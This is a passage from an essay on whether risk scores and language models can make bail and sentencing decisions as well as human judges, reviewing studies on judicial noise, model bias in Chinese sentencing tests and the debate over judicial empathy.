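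The rule would have released some defendants whom the judge jailed, so their outcomes are missing here too. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by comparing judges. For any group of low-scoring defendants, they plotted the share each judge released against the share of those released who then failed. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate how many of the whole group would have failed if all had been released.

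They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the score and the other 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the failure rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The results changed little when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, or when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. A more sophisticated program, similar to Kleinberg and colleagues', did better than 95 per cent of the judges. The differences between judges aren't just luck, because a judge's result in the first half of their cases predicted the result in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64.

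They also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Even the possibility is odd. In the example of the 100 defendants, a judge who followed pure noise did no worse than a lottery, so a judge who does worse must tend to release the riskier people.

Across the city, too, the defendants who were jailed seem to have been safer than those who were released. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.9 per cent failed. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 per cent would have failed if the judges had released everybody, which implies a risk of about 9 per cent among those jailed. Cash bail may be part of the reason, because once a judge sets an amount, whether defendants go home depends on their money. The weaker judges set cash bail more often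 and did especially badly with it. The 14.7 per cent is an extrapolation, and another way of extrapolating gives 13.5 per cent. By the 14.7 per cent estimate, releasing everybody would have lowered the failure rate among released defendants but raised the number of failures from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably rate individual judges, so they split them into a weaker group and a better one. The better group contains every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the score was below 90 per cent, including some who probably did worse. Even so, the failure rate among people this group released was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the score, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

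The better and weaker judges overrode the score equally often, for people with similar scores and records. Angelova and colleagues built a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded information, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done for New York. The two models performed almost identically, slightly worse than the score. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Departing from habit therefore made most judges' decisions worse and a few judges' decisions somewhat better.

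The better and weaker judges differed in how they treated information that the score left out. The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact predicted risk well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, though both predicted failure. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on cash bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

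Weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Over the next four shifts, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often, then returned to normal. Better judges did not react. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. The memorable case felt like experience to the weaker judges, and it led them to jail people whom the score rated low-risk.

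The better judges in this city had little chance to read the defendants. Judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, then announced the decision to a defendant on a video link from the jail. Most hearings lasted under five minutes, the judge typically asked the defendant nothing, and the prosecutor was almost never there. So any information the better judges had that the score left out was mostly on paper.

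Nobody has established what gave the better judges their advantage. Angelova and colleagues coded much of the extra material in the reports, and it explained almost none of that advantage. The better judges may have combined the officer's remarks in ways that a list of yes-or-no entries misses. Or their skill may have been in changing what defendants did rather than predicting it. They were 9 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. A defendant may come to court because he has a treatment place and an officer checking on him.

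Years on the bench made no detectable difference to whether a judge belonged to the better group, and neither did sex, race, politics, a law degree or having been a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to belong to it. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering alternatives. But they tested eight characteristics on 62 judges, so one result this strong could easily turn up by chance. Either way, it does not support the idea that dealing with many offenders teaches a person which ones will offend again.

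Bail judges should be able to learn from practice more easily than judges assessing testimony, because courts find out when released defendants miss court or are arrested again. But the judge who sees a defendant after a new arrest is generally not the one who released him, so most judges never connect their decisions with the results. Angelova and colleagues propose regularly telling judges which of the defendants they released later missed court or were arrested again.

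### A randomised trial of a risk score

If most judges do worse than the score, showing it to judges who didn't have it before should help them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor tool. They randomized whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge either demanded cash bail or released the person on a signature alone. The main outcome was whether the person committed a new crime, which happened in about a quarter of the cases.

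The judge followed the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still went against it in at least a quarter of cases. The number of wrong decisions, either needless cash bail or releases followed by a new crime, did not change significantly. These are interim results from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

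The missing outcomes make it impossible to know exactly how the tool would have done alone, but the data limit the possible answers. The tool would have demanded needless cash bail more often than the judge did, with no significant difference in releases followed by a crime. The judge was clearly preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, neither was clearly preferable.

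The two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants, holding the number of releases fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's actual recommendations, including the threshold at which it switches from release to cash bail. A score can rank people well and still have a threshold that jails too many. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, Dane County's tool may have had a reasonable forecast and an unreasonable *W*. The Wisconsin judge may also have been one of the better judges.

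Advice does sometimes change judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive explicit recommendations. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a defendant absconds after the tool recommended release, the judge can point to the recommendation. This can make a judge more lenient without changing the judge's forecast of whether the defendant will abscond.

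Other judges ignore the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of four large American criminal courts, notes earlier research finding that court staff had mixed opinions of the scores and that some used them in hearings much more than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewing the field, conclude that such tools have so far had modest effects at most.

### Language models as bail judges

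Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the inputs that the Public Safety Assessment uses for each defendant and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. The model was harsher than the judge and would have imposed considerably more needless cash bail, both overall and in every group they examined. It was not significantly better or worse than the judge at avoiding releases that ended in crime.

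The test gave the model little chance to do well. Nobody had trained it on defendants' outcomes, and it received only a few facts, which a simple formula handles well. A language model's likely advantage is that it can read the rest of the report, including the officer's remarks on illness, drugs and money. The better judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied seem to have benefited from similar information. A fairer test would give a strong model of late 2026 the whole report, let it learn from past outcomes, and compare it with each judge at that judge's release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did with the score.

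Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, collected 150,430 bail judgments from five Indian High Courts and trained Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to predict whether the judge had granted bail and to explain why. Versions that had also learned from the wording of the relevant statutes did significantly better than those that had not. The test compared predictions with the judges' decisions, not with whether the accused later fled or offended.

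A model that learns this way will pick up the mistakes that judges share, such as the New York judges' habit of treating very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. It may still be more accurate than individual judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues' imitation was, because it drops the variation between judges and from one day to the next. Another weakness is that the facts come from judgments written after the decision, and a judge who has decided to refuse bail will probably describe the case in a way that supports refusal. A model working from a fresh police file would not have that hint.

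In India, where over three quarters of prisoners are awaiting trial, a mediocre forecast in the first week of custody might do less harm than a good one after eight months. In the judgments that gave the dates when custody began and bail was decided, the accused had spent 255 days in custody on average.

*Judging by Appearances?* (Basu, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) paired the facts of some 16,000 Indian bail cases with mugshots of Illinois prisoners and asked four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, for a decision. The prisoners had no connection to the cases, so their faces gave no information about them. The models predicted the judges' decisions poorly for Black and white men and women alike. When they refused bail to someone whom the Indian judge had released, they were highly confident about 68 per cent of the time. These models are small and already old, but police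 files are likely to contain photographs, and Angelova and colleagues list features of a defendant's appearance among the things that can sway a human judge without predicting anything.

Accuracy improved substantially when Basu and colleagues showed the models similar past cases and trained them further on the facts alone, without the pictures. A court could exclude pictures more simply by not giving the model the photograph.

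## Choosing the length of a sentence

Once the court has convicted Carol Dunn of robbing the pharmacy, the judge has to decide how many years to sentence her to. Later events can't show whether that number was right or wrong, as they can with a bail forecast.

### From a verdict to a number

Judges in many countries choose the length of a sentence in roughly the same way. They use the seriousness of the offence to set a range or a starting point, then increase the sentence for aggravating factors, such as a weapon, and reduce it for mitigating ones, such as an early guilty plea. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraud case from the Chinese province of Hunan. A man named Deng took 50,000 yuan from someone by pretending to own timber he was selling. The criminal code allows up to three years in prison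 for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one. Hunan's high court treats 50,000 yuan as huge, so the higher range applied. Deng had confessed and repaid the money, and the victim had forgiven him, so the court gave him three years, the minimum in that range.

A new judge could have looked up most of this, but it is harder to look up how much weight to give a confession, or whether a factor should lengthen or shorten the sentence. Plus Magazine, a mathematics magazine, notes that drunkenness usually makes an offence worse but can also make the offender seem less responsible. Judges may also disagree about what the sentence is for. In one case the magazine describes, an English trial court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment, and the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison.

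New judges fill these gaps with local custom. Colleagues and lawyers tell them that an unarmed shop robbery by someone with one old conviction "gets three years here", and they see what sentences earlier judges gave. After a while, the customary range feels like a direct perception of how bad the crime was.

That feeling depends on which cases the judge happens to have seen. In *Relative judgments*, Adi Leibovitch argues that judges rank each case against the others in their own caseload. Courts assign cases at random, so some judges get a milder mix than others. Leibovitch matched similar judges from the mild and severe ends of that range and found that those with milder caseloads gave longer sentences and used the aggravated range of the guidelines more often. Carol would probably do worse before a judge who mostly hears shoplifting cases than before one who mostly tries murders. That difference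 would come from the judges' experience and not from anything about her.

### The same file before different judges

In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont to sentence offenders in 20 cases, using identical written reports. In 16 of them the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. In an extortion case, the harshest sentence was 20 years and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient was three years and no fine.

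A larger survey in 1981 gave 208 federal judges the same 16 invented cases. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein went back to its results. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on the same case. Part of the variation arose because some judges were stricter than others across the board. The rest arose because judges disagreed about which offenders deserved more than the usual. Each part had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and together they gave

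√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 years

General strictness is hard to connect with insight into the person being sentenced, because it applies to everyone. Any insight would have to be in how a judge departs from her usual strictness in particular cases. A judge who gives most robbers longer sentences than her colleagues do, but gives single mothers shorter ones, may have understood something about single mothers. She may also be reacting to something irrelevant, or she might choose a different sentence next week. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities. Such departures seem to be common. According to BI Norwegian Business School (2026), judges who are strict on average are often not strict in a particular case, though the exceptions largely cancel out.

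Invented cases may exaggerate the differences. Uhl, a doctoral researcher whose work the University of Cambridge describes, doubts that busy judges give them much attention, since a careless answer has no consequences for anyone. Uhl calls such answers "cheap talk". Real cases avoid this problem, but no two judges sentence the same defendant, so researchers compare judges' average sentences over randomly assigned caseloads. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith did this for American federal courts in 1999. Before the federal sentencing guidelines came into force in 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. Afterwards the gap was 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. An average over a whole caseload captures only a judge's general strictness and hides disagreements about individual defendants, which helps explain why these gaps are so much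 smaller than 3.8 years.

The guidelines also show that judges learn custom on the job. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and Crystal Yang found that differences in sentencing between federal judges then doubled. She also found that judges appointed after the change followed the guidelines less closely than those who had sentenced people when the guidelines were binding, although both groups were equally free to depart from them.

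### GPT, Gemini and Claude against 123 retired judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), accepted by *Justice Quarterly*, compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in the same two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models with a plain instruction, an instruction with a few worked examples, or an instruction to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were. The researchers infer that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

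The model's consistency is believable, but the comparison with judges is uneven. Repeated answers from one model resemble one judge sentencing the same person over and over, while the judges' answers came from 123 different people. Some of the spread among the judges may also be the cheap talk Uhl describes. The comparison is still the relevant one for a defendant, because if every court used the same model, Carol's sentence would depend much less on which courtroom she walked into.

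The claim about accuracy is weaker, because the study measures accuracy by distance from the judges' average, and a program can beat the judges on that measure without reading the file. Suppose five judges read a file and give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they are on average 2.4 years away from it. A program that answers 7 years for every file is 1 year away.

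The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence. They treat the judges' average as a minimal standard and argue that a model that beats the judges by this standard is also closer than they are to any plausible correct sentence. The table shows a check of this claim for the same five judges.

| If the right sentence were | Judges' average error | Error of a program that always answers 7 |
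|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4.0 | 3 |
| 6 years | 2.8 | 1 |
| 8 years | 2.4 | 1 |
| 10 years | 2.8 | 3 |
| 12 years | 4.0 | 5 |

The program does worse than the judges if the right sentence is 10 or 12 years, as two of the five judges thought. So the program can be closer than the judges to the average sentence without being closer to the right one.

The argument does work for a program that hits the average exactly. Write *m* for the judges' average, *T* for the right sentence and *x* for each judge's own answer. Then, whatever *T* is,

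|*m* − *T*| ≤ the average of |*x* − *T*|

If five judges propose sentences that average 8 years, a program that answers 8 is never further from the right sentence than the judges are on average. This holds for any group of people guessing any number. It is a good reason to give judges the average of their colleagues' views, but it doesn't show that the program understands the case. The average also keeps any mistake that the judges share. If all five add a year because the defendant is poor, the average is a year too long.

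The study is good evidence that the models have learned the customary range for these crimes, which a new judge takes years to pick up. The worked examples in some of the prompts may have helped if they included the sentences given in similar cases.

### Testing whether a program weighs the facts

A program that always gives the same sentence fails once the test includes a very different case. If the same five judges give 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 years for a minor assault, they differ from their mean of 2 years by 0.8 years on average, while the program that always answers 7 years is off by 5. Two cases with different offences are enough to detect this program, but not one that gives a typical sentence for each offence.

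To detect whether a program understates the differences between cases, researchers need many files about the same offence with different facts. They can then measure how much the program's sentence changes when the judges' average changes. Suppose judges on average give 3 years for one robbery and 5 for another, and a program gives 4 and 4.2. The program looks accurate because it is never more than a year from the average, but its two sentences differ by only 0.2 years, a tenth of the judges' 2-year difference.

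Researchers can also write the files themselves and change one fact at a time. Adding an early guilty plea or a history of being beaten by the co-defendant should shorten the model's sentence by about as much as it shortens the judges' sentences. It would be worth putting such a fact in a single sentence halfway down a long probation report, where a careless reader would miss it. Changing a fact that the law treats as irrelevant should not affect the sentence. Each judge's answer, like the model's, should be compared with the average of the *other* judges, because an average that included the judge's own answer would make their error look smaller. With five judges, leaving out their own answer raises their average error from 2.4 years to 3.0, but with 123 judges the error barely changes.

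Such a test could also include newly appointed judges. If judges with twenty years' experience react to the buried fact and new ones don't, the experienced judges have learned from experience something about reading a file, and the model's result would show whether it has learned the same thing.

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), an earlier pilot from Haifa, reports a strong correlation between the sentences that language models proposed and those that courts had imposed. Overall severity was similar, and the models agreed closely with each other. The models must have used the case files, because giving every case the same sentence would produce no correlation. However, a fixed list of sentences for each offence would also correlate well if the cases ranged from minor to grave. The pilot was small and is no longer recent. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted its data in October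 2024 as a single 4.4-kilobyte file, about a page or two of text.

*AI in terrorism sentencing* (2024) comes closer to holding the offence constant, because all its cases were attempted murders that Israeli civilian and military courts had treated as terrorism. The system predicted sentences close to the real ones but handled the details of individual cases poorly. One would expect the same from a list of standard sentences for each offence, though the system is at least two years old.

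### Predicting sentences from Chinese judgments

China publishes a very large number of court judgments, and researchers there have built many programs that read the facts of a case and predict the prison term. These programs are good at identifying the right statute and charge, but Chen and colleagues say none predicts sentences satisfactorily. They tested their own system on about 8,000 judgments from one collection and 1,698 longer ones from another. It had to place each sentence in one of ten ranges, from six months or less to more than ten years. They left out death sentences, life sentences, cases with no prison term and cases with several charges.

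| Percentage of sentences in the right range | Main collection | Longer judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier that counts words | 42 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model, prompted for an answer | 11 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger one, prompted for an answer | 38 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on past cases | 42 | 38 |
| Chen and colleagues' system, also built on Qwen3-8B | 46 | 44 |

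On the main collection, a 1990s method with no understanding of the text scores within four points of the best system. It does worse on the longer judgments, which come from a different source, and Chen and colleagues' system performs better there. Their system reads the facts, lists the factors that matter, searches statutes, law books, ten million earlier judgments or 200 local sentencing guidelines for any missing information, and then proposes a sentence. Training rewarded it for choosing a sentence in the right range and gave it a smaller reward when another model approved its list of factors. The second reward was meant to stop it from learning to reach correct answers through bad reasoning.

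Access to the extra sources helped. Partway through training, a version that could search only the statutes scored about three points lower than the full system on the longer judgments. In Deng's case, the full system found the Hunan guideline and predicted three years. An older program, running on GPT-4o mini, cited the correct article of the criminal code but did not work out whether 50,000 yuan counted as "huge" in Hunan, and recommended one to two years. A judge who has worked in Hunan knows the threshold from experience, but for this piece of local custom, at least, the same information was available in a written document.

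How good 46 per cent is depends on how much judges disagree. Suppose ten judges sentenced the same offender, and five chose a sentence in one range, three in another and two in a third. The best possible program would predict the first range and be right half the time. The system may be close to the highest possible accuracy if Chinese judges disagree as much as the American ones did, but it is far below it if they mostly agree. Each real case has only one sentence, so finding out would require several judges to sentence the same test files.

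None of the models in the table was among the strongest available in late 2026. The large Qwen model did better than the small one when neither had special training, which suggests that a current model with access to the guidelines would do better than these.

### Facts that should not count

A program that has learned from judges' sentences may also have learned their prejudices. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took the facts of 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed, one at a time, details that should make no difference. Some concerned people, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, and others concerned the trial, such as the judge's age, the level of the court or whether the court broadcast the hearing online. They left a case out of a comparison if Chinese law made the detail relevant to the crime, as it does with a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Changing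 65 such details produced 177,100 versions of the facts, which they gave to 16 models.

Even at the models' lowest randomness setting, changing the detail changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases. Some of this is instability, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Hu and colleagues therefore checked whether the sentences moved consistently in one direction, making 96 comparisons for each model. At their loosest threshold, chance alone would produce about ten apparent biases per model. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main test had more than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth affected 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age affected only one.

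When sex affected the sentence, models generally treated women more leniently. When household registration did, defendants registered in the countryside tended to get longer terms than those registered in a city. Earlier research found similar patterns among human judges, including in China for rural migrants. Higher courts hear more serious crimes, so models trained on many judgments may also have learned to give longer sentences when a higher court is named, even if the facts are the same. But models also seem to have reacted to the parties' sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so some of the bias probably comes from other text.

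The models whose sentences came closest to the real ones were the most biased. Measuring accuracy by agreement with judges, as the Haifa study did, is therefore a problem, because a program can raise its score by copying the judges' unfairness. Models with more randomness showed fewer biases, apparently because the random variation hid them. A perfectly consistent model can still add the same extra months to every rural defendant's sentence. Yoresh and Zou found that Indian judges are prejudiced in different directions, so a defendant may get a judge who isn't prejudiced against them. Using a single model in every court would remove that chance.

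With so many cases, a difference of a few days can be statistically significant, so the number of biases found is a poor guide to how many months they add to anyone's sentence. The results are also limited because most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, though the one reasoning model, from DeepSeek, was not significantly fairer. Newer models were no fairer than older ones within the sample, which ends in 2025.

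The models' sentences were also inaccurate, differing from the real ones by an average of about 65 months and 219 per cent. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100 per cent, so the models must often have been far too harsh. In the Haifa pilot, the models' severity closely matched that of the courts. The difference may come from the models, the countries, the prompts or the small number of cases in the pilot, and a court would need to test a model on its own cases before trusting either result.

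### Courts that plan to use these tools

South Korea's Supreme Court adopted an AI roadmap in December 2025. Its tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending, according to *Governing adjudication with AI* (Choi and Oh, 2026). The news service Newspim reported in August 2026 that the courts were building their own AI platform, which would also support trials and sentencing (Baek Seung-eun, 2026).

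Choi and Oh reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found that engineers and lawyers hardly read each other's work. No study had both an engineer and a lawyer among its authors, and none of the legal writing evaluated a Korean model. They want the courts to begin with simple models that let a lawyer inspect how each factor is used. They also want developers to predict guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence separately, because predicting the sentence directly from the facts in effect assumes a conviction.

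Virginia courts have given judges a computed risk score at sentencing for years. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions there for drugs, fraud and larceny. The tool recommended alternatives such as probation for people with low scores, which made low-risk offenders significantly more likely to avoid prison. But judges decided when to follow the recommendations, and they still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

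Schwartz worries that a single recommendation hides the other lawful choices. If a court has thousands of past judgments, a sentencing tool could instead show the judge how sentences in similar cases were spread. For Carol, it might show that most judges gave between two and a half and four years, and that a few gave much more, mostly to offenders who carried weapons. A new judge would then know the customary range on the first day, instead of learning it from whichever cases came up, but would still have to decide where in it Carol belongs.

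## Understanding what a decision does to a person

A record of past sentences can show the judge the customary range for robbers like Carol Dunn. To pick a term within that range, the judge also needs some idea of what another year in prison would do to Dunn and her six-year-old son. Most judges have never been in prison themselves, yet many people think a machine can't have such an idea because it has never been locked up or had a child taken away.

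### The same term, felt differently

In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009), the American law professor Adam Kolber imagined two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and serve the same term in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison unpleasant but tolerable. Kolber argued that anyone who thinks offenders should suffer in proportion to their guilt has to accept that these two received different punishments. He argued the same of anyone who wants prison to deter crime, because the deterrent is how bad people expect prison to be.

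The argument awkwardly implies that Carol should serve half as long as the average robber if each month in prison is twice as bad for her, and that a rich man used to comfort could ask for the same reduction. Dan Markel and Chad Flanders replied that the punishment is the loss of liberty, through which the state condemns the crime, so equal terms are equal punishments whatever the prisoners feel. Kolber answered that the state still knows it is causing the extra suffering and has to justify it. The dispute matters less for Carol's son, because he has committed no crime and nobody can say that he deserves what happens to him. Courts in many countries may give some weight to the effect of a sentence on an offender's children.

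A judge who wants to take hardship into account has to predict it, and people are bad at predicting feelings. John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur argued in 2009 that prisoners largely adapt to prison over time, but that the unemployment, illness and broken families that follow release continue to hurt them. A judge who pictures Carol's first night in a cell may therefore overestimate how much hardship a third year adds and overlook what she will face after her release.

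### The argument about empathy

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a good judge can put aside "all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion". *Reassessing the Judicial Empathy Debate* (Cormack, 2021) opens a discussion of modern judges with that passage, and many of them would still agree with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the English word "empathy" appeared only in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it to translate a German term for feeling one's way into something.

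In *Legality and Empathy*, an early defence of empathy in judging, Henderson (1987) rejected the assumption that empathy and the rule of law are incompatible. She thought empathy was the best explanation of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, and that *Bowers v. Hardwick*, which in 1986 let states criminalise gay sex, showed a complete lack of it. She also thought the Court had failed to hear some of the stories that mattered in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion case, even though the plaintiff won, so she did not simply equate empathy with a win for the sympathetic side.

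Barack Obama made the argument a national one. As a candidate in 2007 he said he wanted judges with the empathy to recognise what it is like to be "a young teenage mom", or to be poor, African-American, gay, disabled or old. When a Supreme Court seat fell vacant in May 2009, he said he would look for someone with the quality of "understanding and identifying with people's hopes and struggles". He nominated Sonia Sotomayor, who had said in a speech quoted by Jotwell that she hoped a wise Latina woman "would more often than not reach a better conclusion" than a white man who hadn't lived that life. Her opponents took this as a promise of bias. *Empathy in Measure for Measure* (2018) records the objection: "Empathy for one party is always prejudice against another." At her confirmation hearing Sotomayor distanced herself from the idea of judging with empathy, saying that judges "don't apply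 feelings to facts". MPR News' *We're supposed to see empathy as a bad thing?* (2009) criticised that line as too easy.

Much of this quarrel came from using the word "empathy" for several things. Colby (2012), in *In Defense of Judicial Empathy*, defines empathy as the ability to see a situation from another person's position and feel that person's emotions. Sympathy is feeling sorry for somebody. A judge can understand that Carol dreads losing her son without feeling any dread. The judge can also share some of her dread, or feel sorry for her and want to help. Only the wish to help inclines the judge towards a shorter sentence, and the same judge may understand the cashier's fright just as well.

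Bandes (2015), in *Empathy and Article III*, sharpens the distinction between understanding people's feelings and caring about them with the example of psychopaths, who may read other people's feelings accurately and use the knowledge coldly. Some psychologists say that psychopaths have cognitive empathy but lack emotional empathy, which includes concern. People can also feel great compassion for someone whose thoughts and wishes they have completely misread. Bandes had already conceded, in *Empathetic Judging and the Rule of Law*, that empathy helps a judge grasp what is at stake for each side but doesn't settle who should win.

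Colby argues that judges need empathy because the law constantly requires them to decide whether somebody acted reasonably, or whether one interest outweighs another, and they can't weigh an interest they don't understand. Two of his examples are opinions by Justice Antonin Scalia. In one, Scalia thought it obvious that police may stop young men who run at the sight of them. A critic pointed out that a Black teenager may run because he expects the police to hurt him. In the other, Scalia thought that standing through an official graduation prayer is only a "minimal inconvenience" for a pupil who doesn't share its faith. Colby, who had written about such cases, thought the harm to a teenager trying to fit in was serious.

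These are different kinds of mistake, if they are mistakes. Why young men run from the police is a question of fact, and a judge could read surveys about it. How much it hurts to stand through someone else's prayer and how bad a third year in prison would be for Carol are questions about how severe a harm is.

Colby argues that a judge who rules for the weaker side out of pity is acting lawlessly, but he makes a possible exception for criminal sentencing. He notes that even Scalia saw sentencing as involving discretion "to be compassionate or harsh." A judge who, out of mercy, gives Carol a sentence at the low end of the legal range has broken no rule.

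### Whom judges feel for

People empathise more easily with those who resemble them, and this worries both sides of the argument. Colby cites psychological research on this tendency and takes the studies of judges' daughters and of women on the bench as signs of it. Bandes quotes the federal judge Alex Kozinski, who observed that nobody appoints truly poor people as judges, so the everyday problems of poverty are not close to judges' hearts. A judge who easily sees the point of view of a bank or a police officer may not notice doing so. *Empathy and Justice* (Dorf on Law, 2009) argues that almost everyone feels some empathy, and that liberals and conservatives both choose whom to feel it for.

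Colby and Bandes conclude that judges should make a deliberate effort to understand people unlike themselves, and Bandes adds that having judges from varied backgrounds would do more than individual effort. Hasnas (2009) disagrees in *The 'Unseen' Deserve Empathy, Too*, arguing that rules exist to stop judges from helping the people in front of them at the expense of people they can't see. If Carol gets a short sentence and that encourages someone else to commit a robbery, the cashier they rob will have had no chance to object to Carol's sentence in court.

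Daniel Batson and colleagues had shown something like this in 1995. They told students about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and let them move her up a waiting list for treatment ahead of children in greater need. Of the students asked to imagine how she felt, 73 per cent moved her, compared with 33 per cent of those asked to stay objective. The students heard from Sheri and from none of the other children, so the experiment shows the effect of one-sided empathy, but not whether hearing from everyone would have helped. A judge also can't hear from a cashier who hasn't been robbed yet, and has to consider that person using general knowledge, such as research on whether longer sentences deter crime.

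### What someone who has never been in prison can find out

Much of what the judge needs to know about prison is ordinary information, such as how far the women's prison is from the boy's school, what a phone call costs, how often children can visit, and whether he would go to a relative or to strangers. A probation officer can put all of this in a report. Some of it will surprise people who rely on imagination. The criminologist Joan Petersilia reported that when a county in Oregon let offenders choose between prison and a strictly supervised programme in the community, about a third chose prison. A judge who had offered Carol such a programme out of mercy might have been wrong about which she would prefer.

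Judges can learn more from letters. Carol's sister might describe how the boy behaved during an earlier separation, and the cashier might describe checking the door of the pharmacy every few minutes. But a defendant needs people who can write these letters. One with a large, educated family will send the judge a thick folder, while one who grew up in care may send nothing, though prison may be just as hard on her.

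Visits let judges learn things nobody thought to write down. Jack Weinstein, the federal judge Bandes was writing about, liked to leave the courthouse because he understood a case better when he could "see and hear the real people concerned in their own settings". In September 2022, before Belgium opened a new prison at Haren, near Brussels, about fifty judges and prosecutors volunteered to spend a weekend there as inmates. They could learn how a cell door sounds at night and how it feels to ask permission for everything. But they knew they would go home on Sunday, and they had not lost a job or a child. Their weekend also resembled only the first days of a term, which are a poor guide to the rest if prisoners adapt.

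A few judges know much more about prison because they have been imprisoned. Sol Wachtler was chief judge of New York's highest court until his arrest in 1992. He served a federal sentence for threatening to kidnap the daughter of a former lover, spent part of it in solitary confinement and published a prison memoir. Other judges can read the memoir, and a language model's training data probably includes it or long discussions of it.

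The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks the right kind of reading can teach someone a great deal about what a decision does to a person. In *Poetic Justice* (1995) she borrows Adam Smith's idea of the judicious spectator, who cares about the people in a scene and feels with them but has no personal stake in the outcome. She thinks readers of realist novels practise this stance. One of her examples is a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court held that prisoners have no right to privacy in their cells. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had never been a prisoner, dissented, writing about what letters, snapshots and other cheap possessions may mean to someone who has almost nothing else.

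David Bromwich, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, was among the doubters and thought Smith an ill-chosen ally. He preferred a remark by the pragmatist George Herbert Mead, which he took to explain how an accident of acquaintance may suddenly make one person out of a mass vivid to us. That is a fair account of how empathy starts, but it also explains why Hasnas distrusts empathy, since the accident happens to some people and not to others.

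Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge for many years, was more dismissive. In *Against Ethical Criticism*, he pictures moralists drawing up reading lists for judges and wondering whether Holmes would have decided *Buck v. Bell* differently if he had read more Blake and Jane Austen. In that 1927 case, Holmes let Virginia sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck against her will. Posner is an odd opponent for Nussbaum, because she had taken another of her examples of good literary judging from one of his opinions, about a woman whose male workmates harassed her.

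*Buck v. Bell* is as much a problem for the view that judges learn what a decision does to a person from lived experience as for the view that they learn it from novels. Holmes survived three wounds as a young man in the Civil War, and his knowledge of sacrifice made Buck's look small to him. He drew on that experience in his opinion, reasoning that if the nation could ask its best citizens for their lives, it could ask people like her for what he called "lesser sacrifices".

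### A fact, a skill or a motive

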